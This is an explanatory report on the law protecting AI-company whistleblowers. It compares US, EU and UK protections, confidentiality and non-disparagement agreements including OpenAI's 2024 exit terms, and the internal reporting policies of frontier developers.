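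The bill requires an employee to file a complaint with the Labor Department before suing, under the procedure of an aviation safety law that allows 90 days. Legal 500 describes the bill as giving employees six years to file a claim, but that limit applies to the later lawsuit. An employee who relied on it could miss the 90-day deadline and lose her claim. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same procedure but sets its own deadline of 180 days, and the bill could also set its own.

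The most important protection is the one for reports of danger. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it is needed because law lags behind new technology. They compare AI with the music-sharing service Napster, whose legality courts settled only about two years after its launch, when similar services had already appeared. Hidden capability work is close to their example of a company that finds its model can carry out devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results. They consider it at least highly uncertain whether this is illegal.

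### What its supporters would change

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but propose many amendments, drawing on research by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA). Their most persuasive objection is to the words "failure to appropriately respond". The bill takes its standard of danger from the law that protects federal employees, but that law has no such condition. An AI employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had failed to respond appropriately. The company could cite almost any response in its defence. In the capability case, it might say that it had restricted the model to a hundred trusted users, and the researcher would have to persuade a court that this was inadequate. Deleting the words would solve the problem with little downside.

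The bill also doesn't cover reports about violations of state law, although nearly all American AI safety law is state law. An employee who reported that her company had broken its framework under SB 53 would have no federal protection unless she could also show a danger or a breach of federal law. Gitau and colleagues propose adding AI-related state laws to the bill and explicitly listing state regulators among the recipients of protected reports.

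The bill also leaves a gap for outside evaluators such as METR, whose staff work for METR and not for the developer whose models they test. If a developer cut off an evaluator's access because one of its staff had warned the government, the bill would probably not help that person. The proposed wording would protect anyone whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. It might also help employees of some data-labelling companies, though an American court could well refuse to apply the act to workers in Nairobi.

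Double back pay may not cover a senior AI employee's losses, because salary is only part of what she earns. If a researcher earning $500,000 a year won her case after a year without work, she would receive $1 million in back pay, plus interest. If the dismissal also cost her $2 million in unvested shares, she would still be worse off unless the court counted them as compensation, and Gitau and colleagues say the case law on this is unsettled. They would have the bill explicitly cover equity and forbid employers to retaliate through an employee's visa, a threat that may frighten a foreign researcher more than losing pay.

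Several amendments are meant to deter retaliation. One would let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. For a developer with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million, fifty times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. Individuals who retaliated deliberately could face prison. Under another amendment, punishing someone within 90 days of a report would be presumed to be retaliation unless the company could show otherwise. Courts could also order a company to stop retaliating before the case was over. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to people who help a colleague report and to people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal.

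In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, tried a second route through Congress, proposing nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. The House's draft of the defence bill separately included a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department, with some protection for people who disclose them, but *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) described the programme's other details as vague.

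In late September Grassley tried to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Legal 500 still listed it as pending on 5 November, so the attempt evidently failed. It is unclear whether the final defence bill will contain the amendment. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, like the chip-smuggling bill, will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January.

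### How much should the law protect?

The bill has wide support. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the responsible Senate committee in favour of it. Bullock and Arnold, writing in June 2025, found no substantial pushback from industry. They note that even some opponents of heavier AI regulation, such as the investor Martin Casado and the policy analyst Dean Ball, had welcomed the whistleblower protection in SB 53. Such protection requires very little of companies beyond not punishing people who report.

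There are still serious arguments against protecting every disclosure about a frontier model. LawAI argues that a company could then hire a rival's engineer and obtain the rival's model weights or training methods under the guise of whistleblowing, which would give developers less reason to invest in research. A public disclosure about a dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. These are good reasons to restrict who may receive the information, but much weaker reasons to deny protection to someone who reports confidentially to the government. The federal bill protects only reports made to officials or within the company.

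Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Employees need further recourse when nobody acts on their warnings. But the amendment would have to distinguish between telling a reporter that a test went badly and publishing the test, because only publication is likely to help someone copy the dangerous ability.

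Another worry is that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for companies to know which employees they may dismiss. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal employees have used this standard for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how bad it would be. The researcher with a log of a successful cyberattack could address all three. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone within ten years would struggle to show that the harm was likely or close enough in time, and Bullock and Arnold think the bill probably would not protect reports of highly speculative harms. This limitation matters because many of AI employees' public warnings are of that kind. But if the law protected any sincere forecast, companies would find it hard to dismiss any employee who had written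 one.

Strong protection could also attract weak reports from people who expect to lose their jobs for other reasons. This concern is reasonable because, in the experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, protection based on belief alone increased both true and false reports. The proposed 90-day presumption would make such reports more tempting. A company with proper records of an employee's poor work could rebut the presumption, but it would have to pay lawyers to do so.

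Congress could also weaken protection without amending a whistleblower law. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report legal violations, and in AI most of the relevant duties come from state law. The proposed FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing duties on developers about risk transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), although one of its sponsors has described a version that would let more protective state laws stand. Employees would lose little if equivalent federal duties replaced the state ones, but without a replacement, an employee who reported a broken safety framework would no longer be reporting a violation.

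In a letter with other groups, Transparency International U.S. (2025) supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but said it "only fulfils its potential if we have meaningful AI laws". The Great American AI Act, a House draft, would protect whistleblowers but would also freeze state AI laws for three years. A 2026 Utah bill would have let AI whistleblowers sue, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

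### The European Union

European law covers more people and, under certain conditions, lets them go to the press. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and people who have left. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer for helping. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of that act from August 2026.

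The person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. The information can be about a breach that has not happened yet but very probably will, or about an attempt to conceal one. This helps the data engineer considerably, because his company breaks no disclosure rule until it releases the model. In California he might have to wait for the release before he had a violation to report, but in the EU he could report earlier if he had good evidence that the company meant to publish a misleading summary.

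Whistleblowers may report inside the company or go directly to an authority. For general-purpose models, the natural recipient is the AI Office, which opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can write anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. Article 87 did not protect people who used the tool in its first nine months. During that time, the directive protected them only if the breach also fell under another law on its list, such as one on product safety or data protection.

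Someone who goes public is protected in any of these circumstances:

- they reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within three months (six in some cases);
- they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public;
- they reasonably believe that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to it would expose them to retaliation, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

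If the company then dismisses the person, it must prove that it had a justified reason unrelated to the report. Each member state sets its own remedies, but they must include full compensation and temporary relief during the case.

The directive protects a report about a danger only if the danger involves a breach of the law. If a model used only inside a company falls outside the AI Act, a warning about it may fall outside Article 87 too. The directive also has limited reach outside the EU. A researcher in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but if his employer dismisses him for it, an American court will normally apply American law. Section 1102.5 would not help him if his employer had breached only a European regulation.

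### The United Kingdom

British law matters to AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects employees and many other workers, including agency staff, but generally not people who are genuinely self-employed. The worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show wrongdoing of certain kinds, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to anyone's health or safety, or the deliberate concealment of any of these. A danger qualifies even if nobody has breached a legal duty, and it doesn't have to be catastrophic.

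The simplest route is to tell the employer. Workers can also tell a regulator on an official list if the matter falls within its remit and they reasonably believe the information is substantially true. The list includes the data protection regulator, but apparently no body responsible for the safety of frontier models. Telling the press is harder, because workers must not act for personal gain, the disclosure must be reasonable, and they must normally have raised the matter already or have reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. These conditions are looser for exceptionally serious failures. An employment tribunal can award uncapped compensation and order the employer to keep paying a dismissed worker until the hearing.

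### The three cases by law

Each entry in the table is for an employee of a large developer who works where the law applies and reports confidentially to a recipient the law allows. The entries are interpretations of the legal texts, because courts have decided almost no cases about AI employees.

| Law | Cluster case | Data case | Capability case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | **Possibly.** She needs reason to believe that the incomplete list broke a law, such as the ban on knowingly false statements to federal agencies. | **Depends on what he reports.** Copying that he reasonably believes breaks copyright or privacy law counts now; the missing description probably counts only after release. | **Possibly.** He needs reason to believe that the company broke its framework or withheld a required summary. |
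| California, SB 53 | **Probably not.** Managing safety risks is not her job. | **Probably not.** The same limit applies to him. | **Probably.** He tests for dangerous abilities, but the risk must reach the catastrophic threshold. |
| New York and Illinois, general laws | **Possibly.** She needs a violation or a specific danger. | **Depends on what he reports.** Illegal copying counts; secrecy alone may not. | **Probably.** A substantial and specific danger to the public is enough. |
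| Sarbanes-Oxley | **Only if the hidden hall misled shareholders** of a listed company. | **Only if the company misled shareholders**, for example about its legal risks. | **Only if the company misled shareholders** about the model or its safeguards. |
| Dodd-Frank | **Only for a securities violation** that she reported to the SEC before the retaliation. | **Only for a securities violation**, on the same condition. | **Only for a securities violation**, on the same condition. |
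| Federal contractor laws | **Possibly**, if the list was part of a federal contract. | **Possibly**, if the collection broke a law related to the contract. | **Possibly.** The laws cover dangers to public safety, but a court might require a link to the contract. |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | **Possibly.** She needs a federal violation or a danger. | **Depends on what he reports.** Copyright infringement counts; a breach of California's training-data law does not. | **Probably**, unless the company can show that it responded appropriately. |
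| EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | **Only if the hall hides a breach**, such as an undeclared model above 10²⁵ FLOP meant for the EU market. | **Probably**, even before release, if a misleading summary is very likely. | **Unclear.** The AI Act may not cover a model in purely internal use. |
| United Kingdom | **Possibly.** She needs a broken legal duty, a crime or a danger. | **Probably**, if he reasonably believes that the collection breaks copyright or data protection law. | **Probably**, if he tells his employer; no listed regulator clearly covers the danger. |

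## Can contracts and trade-secret law silence an employee?

A law against retaliation may not stop a company from suing an employee for breaking a contract or revealing a trade secret. LawAI warns that AI companies can neutralise a whistleblower law by having staff sign broad non-disclosure agreements, unless the law makes those agreements unenforceable. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against people who reported wrongdoing. But an employee can't know what a court will do, and the prospect of a lawsuit may keep her quiet.

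### What employees sign

A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information. Employees usually sign one when they join, and it continues to apply after they leave. It mainly deters people from disclosing evidence. For example, a researcher may tell a reporter that he no longer trusts his company, but not describe the test result that changed his mind.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids the signer from criticising the company, even using public information. Companies tend to ask employees to sign one when they leave. These agreements deter people from giving opinions and general warnings, like Jacob Coxon's about Anthropic, which contained almost nothing confidential.

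An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. This keeps the evidence out of public view, though the clause doesn't forbid anyone to speak. If the writers who sued Meta over pirated books had been employees with such a clause, the messages from Meta's engineers might never have come out. California tried to stop employers from requiring these clauses, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that federal arbitration law overrides the ban.

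Equity can deter employees from saying things the company dislikes. AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest (become the employee's own) in stages, so they have a reason to stay quiet until the next vesting date. At Anthropic, the first shares vest after six months, Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI ended a vesting restriction for new hires in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

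The pressure is much greater if the company can also take back vested shares, because there is then no date after which the employee can speak freely. A private company can also exclude someone from its tender offers, in which staff may sell shares to investors. Anthropic's stock-market listing should weaken that threat, since its shareholders can eventually sell on the open market.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

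Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that combined several of these terms. It forbade them from ever criticising the company, according to a report by the news site Vox that Willison (2024) quotes. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes the agreement as covering disparaging statements to "any third party", which on its face includes a regulator. According to the essay, seven people had publicly said the terms did not bind them. Outsiders could not tell who else was bound, because those who had signed were not allowed to say so.

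Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement that would have restricted his freedom to criticise the company. According to TIME, his refusal put about $2 million in equity at risk, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied, so he could criticise OpenAI but not disclose confidential information he had learned there.

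Vox published its report on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it.

On 22 May Vox published leaked company documents. One, dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman, gave the company that handles OpenAI's equity almost unlimited power over former employees' shares, according to Business Insider. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that other senior executives had also signed such documents. Altman's signature shows that he approved the document, but not that he had read the relevant passage. Vox also found two cases in which departing employees had seven days to sign. California requires employers to allow at least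 five working days to consult a lawyer, so the deadline may have been legal, but it left employees little time to decide whether to make a lifelong promise to protect their valuable equity.

OpenAI reversed itself on 23 May, telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles, carrying a CNBC report, says the company also promised to stop enforcing the non-disparagement terms and to remove them from its exit papers. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had presumably promised not to criticise the employee either. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore describes the release as covering a majority of past employees. Former employees were still bound by their duties of confidentiality.

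### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter. All four of the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. They and the other signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
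2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public as well as those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

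OpenAI had already granted much of the first request. The fourth goes furthest because it would let employees disclose confidential information to the public. The signatories accepted that employees should use a company's anonymous process first if it had an adequate one, but wanted them to be free to go public until it did. No major developer appears to have accepted the fourth request in full.

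### The complaint to the SEC

One or more current or former OpenAI employees had also complained to the SEC. Their lawyer, Stephen M. Kohn, called the company's agreements clear violations of the Dodd-Frank Act (*Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, 2024). In a letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July, the whistleblowers alleged that staff needed OpenAI's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities and had signed away their right to whistleblower rewards. They wanted the SEC to fine the company for every improper agreement, according to Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*.

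Senator Chuck Grassley followed up on 1 August, asking Altman how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to talk to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it (Grassley, 2024). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's policy protected reports to any national, federal, state or local agency, according to Press Herald (2024). She also said OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees in May, but did not mention the exception for mutual agreements.

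As of December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have announced any investigation, fine or settlement in the case. It usually investigates in private, so the matter may still be open. But Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (March 2026) reported that the agency was putting less emphasis on enforcing its rule against such agreements. A later administration could still act, but if the usual five-year limit on civil penalties applies, it would have only until spring 2029, a few months after the current presidential term ends, to seek penalties over an agreement signed in spring 2024.

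### Limits on confidentiality contracts

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17. The rule, published in eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, prohibits any action to impede a person from communicating directly with the SEC's staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for some information covered by legal privilege.

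The SEC has enforced the rule based on a contract's wording alone. In 2015 it settled with the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement that could have discouraged employees from contacting the SEC, although it did not allege that KBR had actually stopped anyone (Holland & Knight, *Overblown?*, 2022). The OpenAI whistleblowers cited this case in their letter (copy at Law360). The SEC also fined a private company, Monolith Resources, in 2023, so OpenAI's private ownership would not have exempted it from the rule. Bishop, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, objects that a ban on "any action" is outrageously broad. For AI employees the rule is more likely to be too narrow, because it covers only reports to the SEC about securities law.

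Federal trade-secret law has a broader exception. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Since 2016, section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code has made people immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret:

- in confidence, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law; or
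- in a court filing under seal.

The Government Publishing Office's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* extends the immunity to contractors and consultants. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, or in a policy that the agreements refer to. The penalty for leaving it out is weak. The employer cannot recover extra damages or legal fees if it later sues that employee for misusing a trade secret.

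The option of going to an attorney is probably the most useful part for AI employees, many of whom need help working out whether anyone has broken a law. But the immunity does not cover a report about a danger that breaks no law. It apparently does not cover a report to a foreign regulator such as the EU's AI Office either, because it lists only American officials. The text also refers only to trade-secret law, so a company could still try to sue for breach of contract, and the employee would have to argue that enforcing the contract was against public policy.

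California restricts the contracts themselves. Section 1102.5 forbids employers from adopting rules that prevent the reports it protects. The section has an exception for trade secrets, which the federal immunity partly offsets. A newer state law, the Silenced No More Act, limits agreements that stop employees from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, and it does not specify whom they may tell. California passed the act mainly to address harassment and discrimination. It refers to any conduct an employee reasonably believes is unlawful, but it is unclear whether a court would apply that to copying books for training data.

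SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from using contracts to prevent covered employees from making the reports it protects, including reports of catastrophic dangers that break no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend this approach to AI workers nationwide, whatever their role. Bullock and Arnold point out that the Act's ban on waivers covers company policies and conditions of employment as well as contracts, and Sayidali and colleagues note that it also bars arbitration clauses agreed before a dispute. The Act would therefore have overridden OpenAI's exit agreement if a former employee reported to the government, but not if they gave an interview to Vox.

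### Journalists and outside evaluators

Most of these limits apply only to reports to officials, lawyers or people inside the company, because an official can act on a trade secret without publishing it, while a newspaper that prints it reveals it to every competitor. Bullock and Arnold note that even the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. The constitutional right to free speech limits the government, not a private employer's contracts. It often protects a newspaper that publishes truthful information, but it doesn't release the source from a promise of confidentiality.

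An outside evaluator such as METR is not a government official and is not normally an attorney. An employee who sends it a suppressed test result without permission therefore has little more protection than one who sends the result to a reporter, even though the evaluator could keep it confidential. OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed in October of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. A company can authorise its staff to speak to an evaluator, which is close to what the Right to Warn signatories wanted. A law could also protect these disclosures by adding approved evaluators to its list of permitted recipients, a much smaller step than protecting disclosures to the press.

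European law gives employees more protection. Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, a person who meets the conditions for going public is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of law. In the United Kingdom, a contract term is void to the extent that it stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, including one to the press that meets the law's stricter tests.

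The British government's newer plans on non-disclosure agreements would do little to help AI whistleblowers. The Employment Rights Act 2025 contains a ban on agreements that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination. The ban would help a Google DeepMind researcher who had been sexually harassed, but not one who wanted to describe a dangerous model. The government planned to consult on the exceptions in 2026, and the ban does not appear to be in force yet.

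### Taking documents

An employee who tells an official what she knows takes a smaller legal risk than one who copies the company's files. The trade-secret immunity does not excuse "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means", so it would not protect an engineer who accessed a project she had no clearance for.

Courts have also considered how much an employee took. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), the federal appeals court covering California ruled against a woman who had copied about 11 gigabytes of her employer's data before suing it for fraud. She had signed a confidentiality agreement, and the court found the copying far too indiscriminate to excuse. In a later California case, an internal auditor at the bank BofI had copied files to support his reports to regulators. The judge was willing to consider whether he had reasonably needed them, and in 2022 a jury awarded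 him $1.5 million for retaliation.

An employee can much more easily defend taking a few relevant files that she already uses at work than taking a whole folder. If an agency has the power to demand the files, she can instead leave them where they are and tell it exactly which ones to demand. The company may delete them first, though destroying evidence to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime.

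### Classified and export-controlled information

Some AI companies work for the military, and employees on classified projects face much stricter rules. Giving classified information to someone not entitled to receive it can be a crime whatever the employee's motive, and American courts have not recognised a defence for public-interest disclosures. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, who worked for an intelligence contractor, to more than five years in prison for sending one classified report to a news site. The trade-secret immunity doesn't apply to such charges. An employee would need to report to an inspector general, a congressional intelligence committee or another recipient with the right clearance, and an ordinary state hotline would not qualify. The EU's directive does not override national rules on classified information either.

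Export controls apply to unclassified technology, such as some designs for advanced chips. It can be an offence to send controlled files abroad, or to show them to a foreign national in the United States, without a required licence. An employee who gave a chip design to a foreign journalist might therefore break export law as well as her contract. She could probably disclose a shipment to China without revealing any controlled technology.

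### Why companies want confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the product of a very expensive training run for almost nothing, and the company can't undo the theft. The threat comes both from states such as China, as the conviction of the former Google employee showed, and from rivals. OpenAI told a court in October 2026 that a former employee had taken files about an unreleased product to Apple, which had itself made nearly identical allegations (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). These claims remain unproven. California voids most agreements not to join a competitor, so companies there depend more on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law.

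Confidentiality can also help safety. It can keep dangerous details from criminals, and it may let engineers write more frankly about a model's faults because they don't expect their messages to be published. The Right to Warn signatories themselves agreed that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

But these arguments only justify keeping weights, methods and dangerous details secret, not a lifelong ban on criticism based on public facts or a rule against mentioning the ban. OpenAI dropped those terms within a week of the first press report and kept its confidentiality requirements, which suggests it did not need the ban on criticism to protect its technology.

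### The three cases by recipient

The table assumes that each employee works in California, has signed an ordinary non-disclosure agreement and describes only what they learned in their normal work. It covers the risk of a lawsuit over the disclosure, not the risk of dismissal. Courts have not decided cases like these, so the entries are interpretations.

| Case | Confidential report to a regulator | Report to a journalist |
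|---|---|---|
| Cluster case | **Low risk if she suspects a violation**, such as a knowingly false list sent to a federal agency. If she suspects none, the trade-secret immunity doesn't apply, and the company could rely on her contract. | **High risk.** The hall's size and use are probably confidential. Pointing out a building that anyone can see is safer, unless she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement. |
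| Data case | **Low risk with an American official**, if he suspects that the copying breaks copyright or privacy law. Sending the list of sources to the EU's AI Office is riskier, because the American immunity does not appear to cover it. | **High risk.** The list of sources may be a trade secret. A court might refuse to enforce his contract if the collection was illegal, but he could not count on it. |
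| Capability case | **Low risk if he suspects that the company broke its safety framework.** If he reports only a catastrophic danger, SB 53 overrides his contract, but the federal immunity still requires a suspected violation, so he should leave out technical secrets. | **High risk**, especially if he hands over test logs. Saying only that the model is dangerous reveals less, but the result itself is probably confidential. |

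## How well do internal reporting channels work?

Employees who raise a concern inside the company disclose nothing to outsiders, so they normally break no confidentiality agreement. Most whistleblowers report internally first. The drawback is that the company investigates itself. Among the large AI developers, only OpenAI has published a full policy on how it investigates concerns, and none regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what came of them.

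### One report, step by step

Suppose the researcher in the capability case works for a company with a well-designed channel. He writes his report at home, on a website run by an outside firm, and receives a password. He can use it to log in again and answer the investigator's questions without giving his name. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal channel. It gives the company seven days to acknowledge his report and then three months to tell him what it has done.

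If the researcher gives his name, only the few people handling the case should learn it. The investigator must not work for anyone the report accuses, and must understand AI well enough to read a test log. A report about an executive should go past management to a committee of the board. *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), a rating by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also assesses whether policies provide a right of appeal to an independent reviewer or a board committee, and checks on retaliation for at least a year after the case closes. The researcher should be free to go to a regulator if the company still does nothing, or to go there first without the company's permission.

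### What California requires

SB 53 has required large frontier developers to run an anonymous reporting channel since 1 January 2026. Covered employees can use it to report what they believe in good faith to be a violation of SB 53 or a catastrophic danger. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share each report and its response with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Frontier developers of any size must also inform covered employees of their rights, for example by permanently displaying a notice or by sending a written one every year.

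These are useful minimums, but SB 53 doesn't require an independent investigator, a deadline for finishing the investigation, or an appeal. The company also doesn't have to open the channel to anyone except covered employees, whose jobs involve managing safety risks, so the engineers in the cluster and data cases probably have no right to use it.

European rules encourage companies to publish their whistleblower policies but don't require it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), the Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include reminding workers of the whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find, for instance on the company's website.

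### Who has published a policy

In July 2025 AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, began a campaign to make AI companies publish their whistleblowing policies. It looked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral, and found that five of the six had not done so (AIWI's *AI Companies* is the campaign's page). The exception was OpenAI, which had published its policy in October 2024 after the scandal over its exit agreements. One company, which AIWI won't name, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

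Anthropic published a partial policy in December 2025, which brought the number down to four of six. In late January 2026, AIWI still listed the policies of xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as unpublished, and none of the three appears to have released a full policy since.

AI companies that have not published their whistleblowing policies seem to gain little by waiting. These policies describe procedures rather than trade secrets, and someone choosing between job offers might want to compare them. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees" (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025)). ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, publishes its policy, as do Heineken and Tata Steel. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing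 cases.

The table's OpenAI column comes from the company's own policy, and the Anthropic column comes from AIWI's description of the published part of Anthropic's policy. The Google DeepMind and xAI columns rely mainly on the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Meta did not answer the survey, so its column relies on the institute's ratings, which are weaker evidence.

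| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy public? | Yes | In part | Only Google's code of conduct | Only in fragments | No |
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services; in the EU, former employees too | Employees and board members; apparently also research partners | Current and former employees, contractors, academic partners, suppliers | Unclear | Employees |
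| Subjects | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy; unpublished policies cover the rest | Violations of law, safety concerns, misleading statements to outsiders | General misconduct; nothing specific to AI safety | Violations of law |
| To whom | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, a hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | Board, compliance, legal, HR, an outside party | An outside provider, among others | Managers, legal, HR |
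| Anonymous? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with no stated technical safeguards |
| Outcomes published? | No | No | No | No | No |

The row on subjects matters a great deal for hidden work. In the survey, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that employees could report misleading communications about AI capabilities, or gaps between the company's public statements and its actions. OpenAI did not select that option, and its 2026 policy doesn't list such gaps among its examples. An OpenAI employee could still report a misleading statement that breaks the law, but employees who notice a discrepancy often can't tell whether it is illegal.

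### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised on 12 January, treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally violating OpenAI's own AI safety policies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, and promises an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. For some kinds of report, including those about retaliation, it may contact the person who made the report again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

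OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith worry that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. The compliance team reviews the concern with experts and can pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the procedure for misconduct. OpenAI tells people who raise a safety concern anonymously that Compliance will follow up and say when the review has ended, but it gives no time limit for the review.

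AIWI's preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), judged that the new policy at least partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made on the previous version, and called it the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. AIWI found no right of appeal, no performance measures, and little to show how independent the compliance team is from executives. The policy also leaves out several things SB 53 requires, including monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. SB 53 applies regardless, and OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but employees can't tell from the policy whether it does.

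The policy also counts leaks to the media as misconduct, so the same investigators may handle both a complaint about secrecy and a search for whoever told a journalist about it.

Anthropic's channel is narrower but has a clearer recipient. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing dangerous capabilities. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about him go to the company's president, who is also a founder and the chief executive's sister. Both probably understand the issues better than most compliance officers, but neither is independent of the leadership. Anthropic also controls the channel's scope, since employees can no longer use it to report breaches of a promise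 once the company drops that promise from the policy.

### What the ratings measure

In November 2025, before either of these policies came out, the Future of Life Institute gave eight companies scores out of 10. Among them, Google scored 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0.

The leading developers had documented fairly well what an employee may report, but had written much less about what happens after a report. For provisions specific to AI safety, such as protecting someone who reports a breach of a safety framework, Anthropic and Google scored 9 and OpenAI 7. For how they investigate reports, the three scored between 1 and 3. All eight companies, including three Chinese ones, scored zero for appeals, for measuring how well the channel works, and for acknowledging reports within seven days. OpenAI's new deadlines would presumably raise its score.

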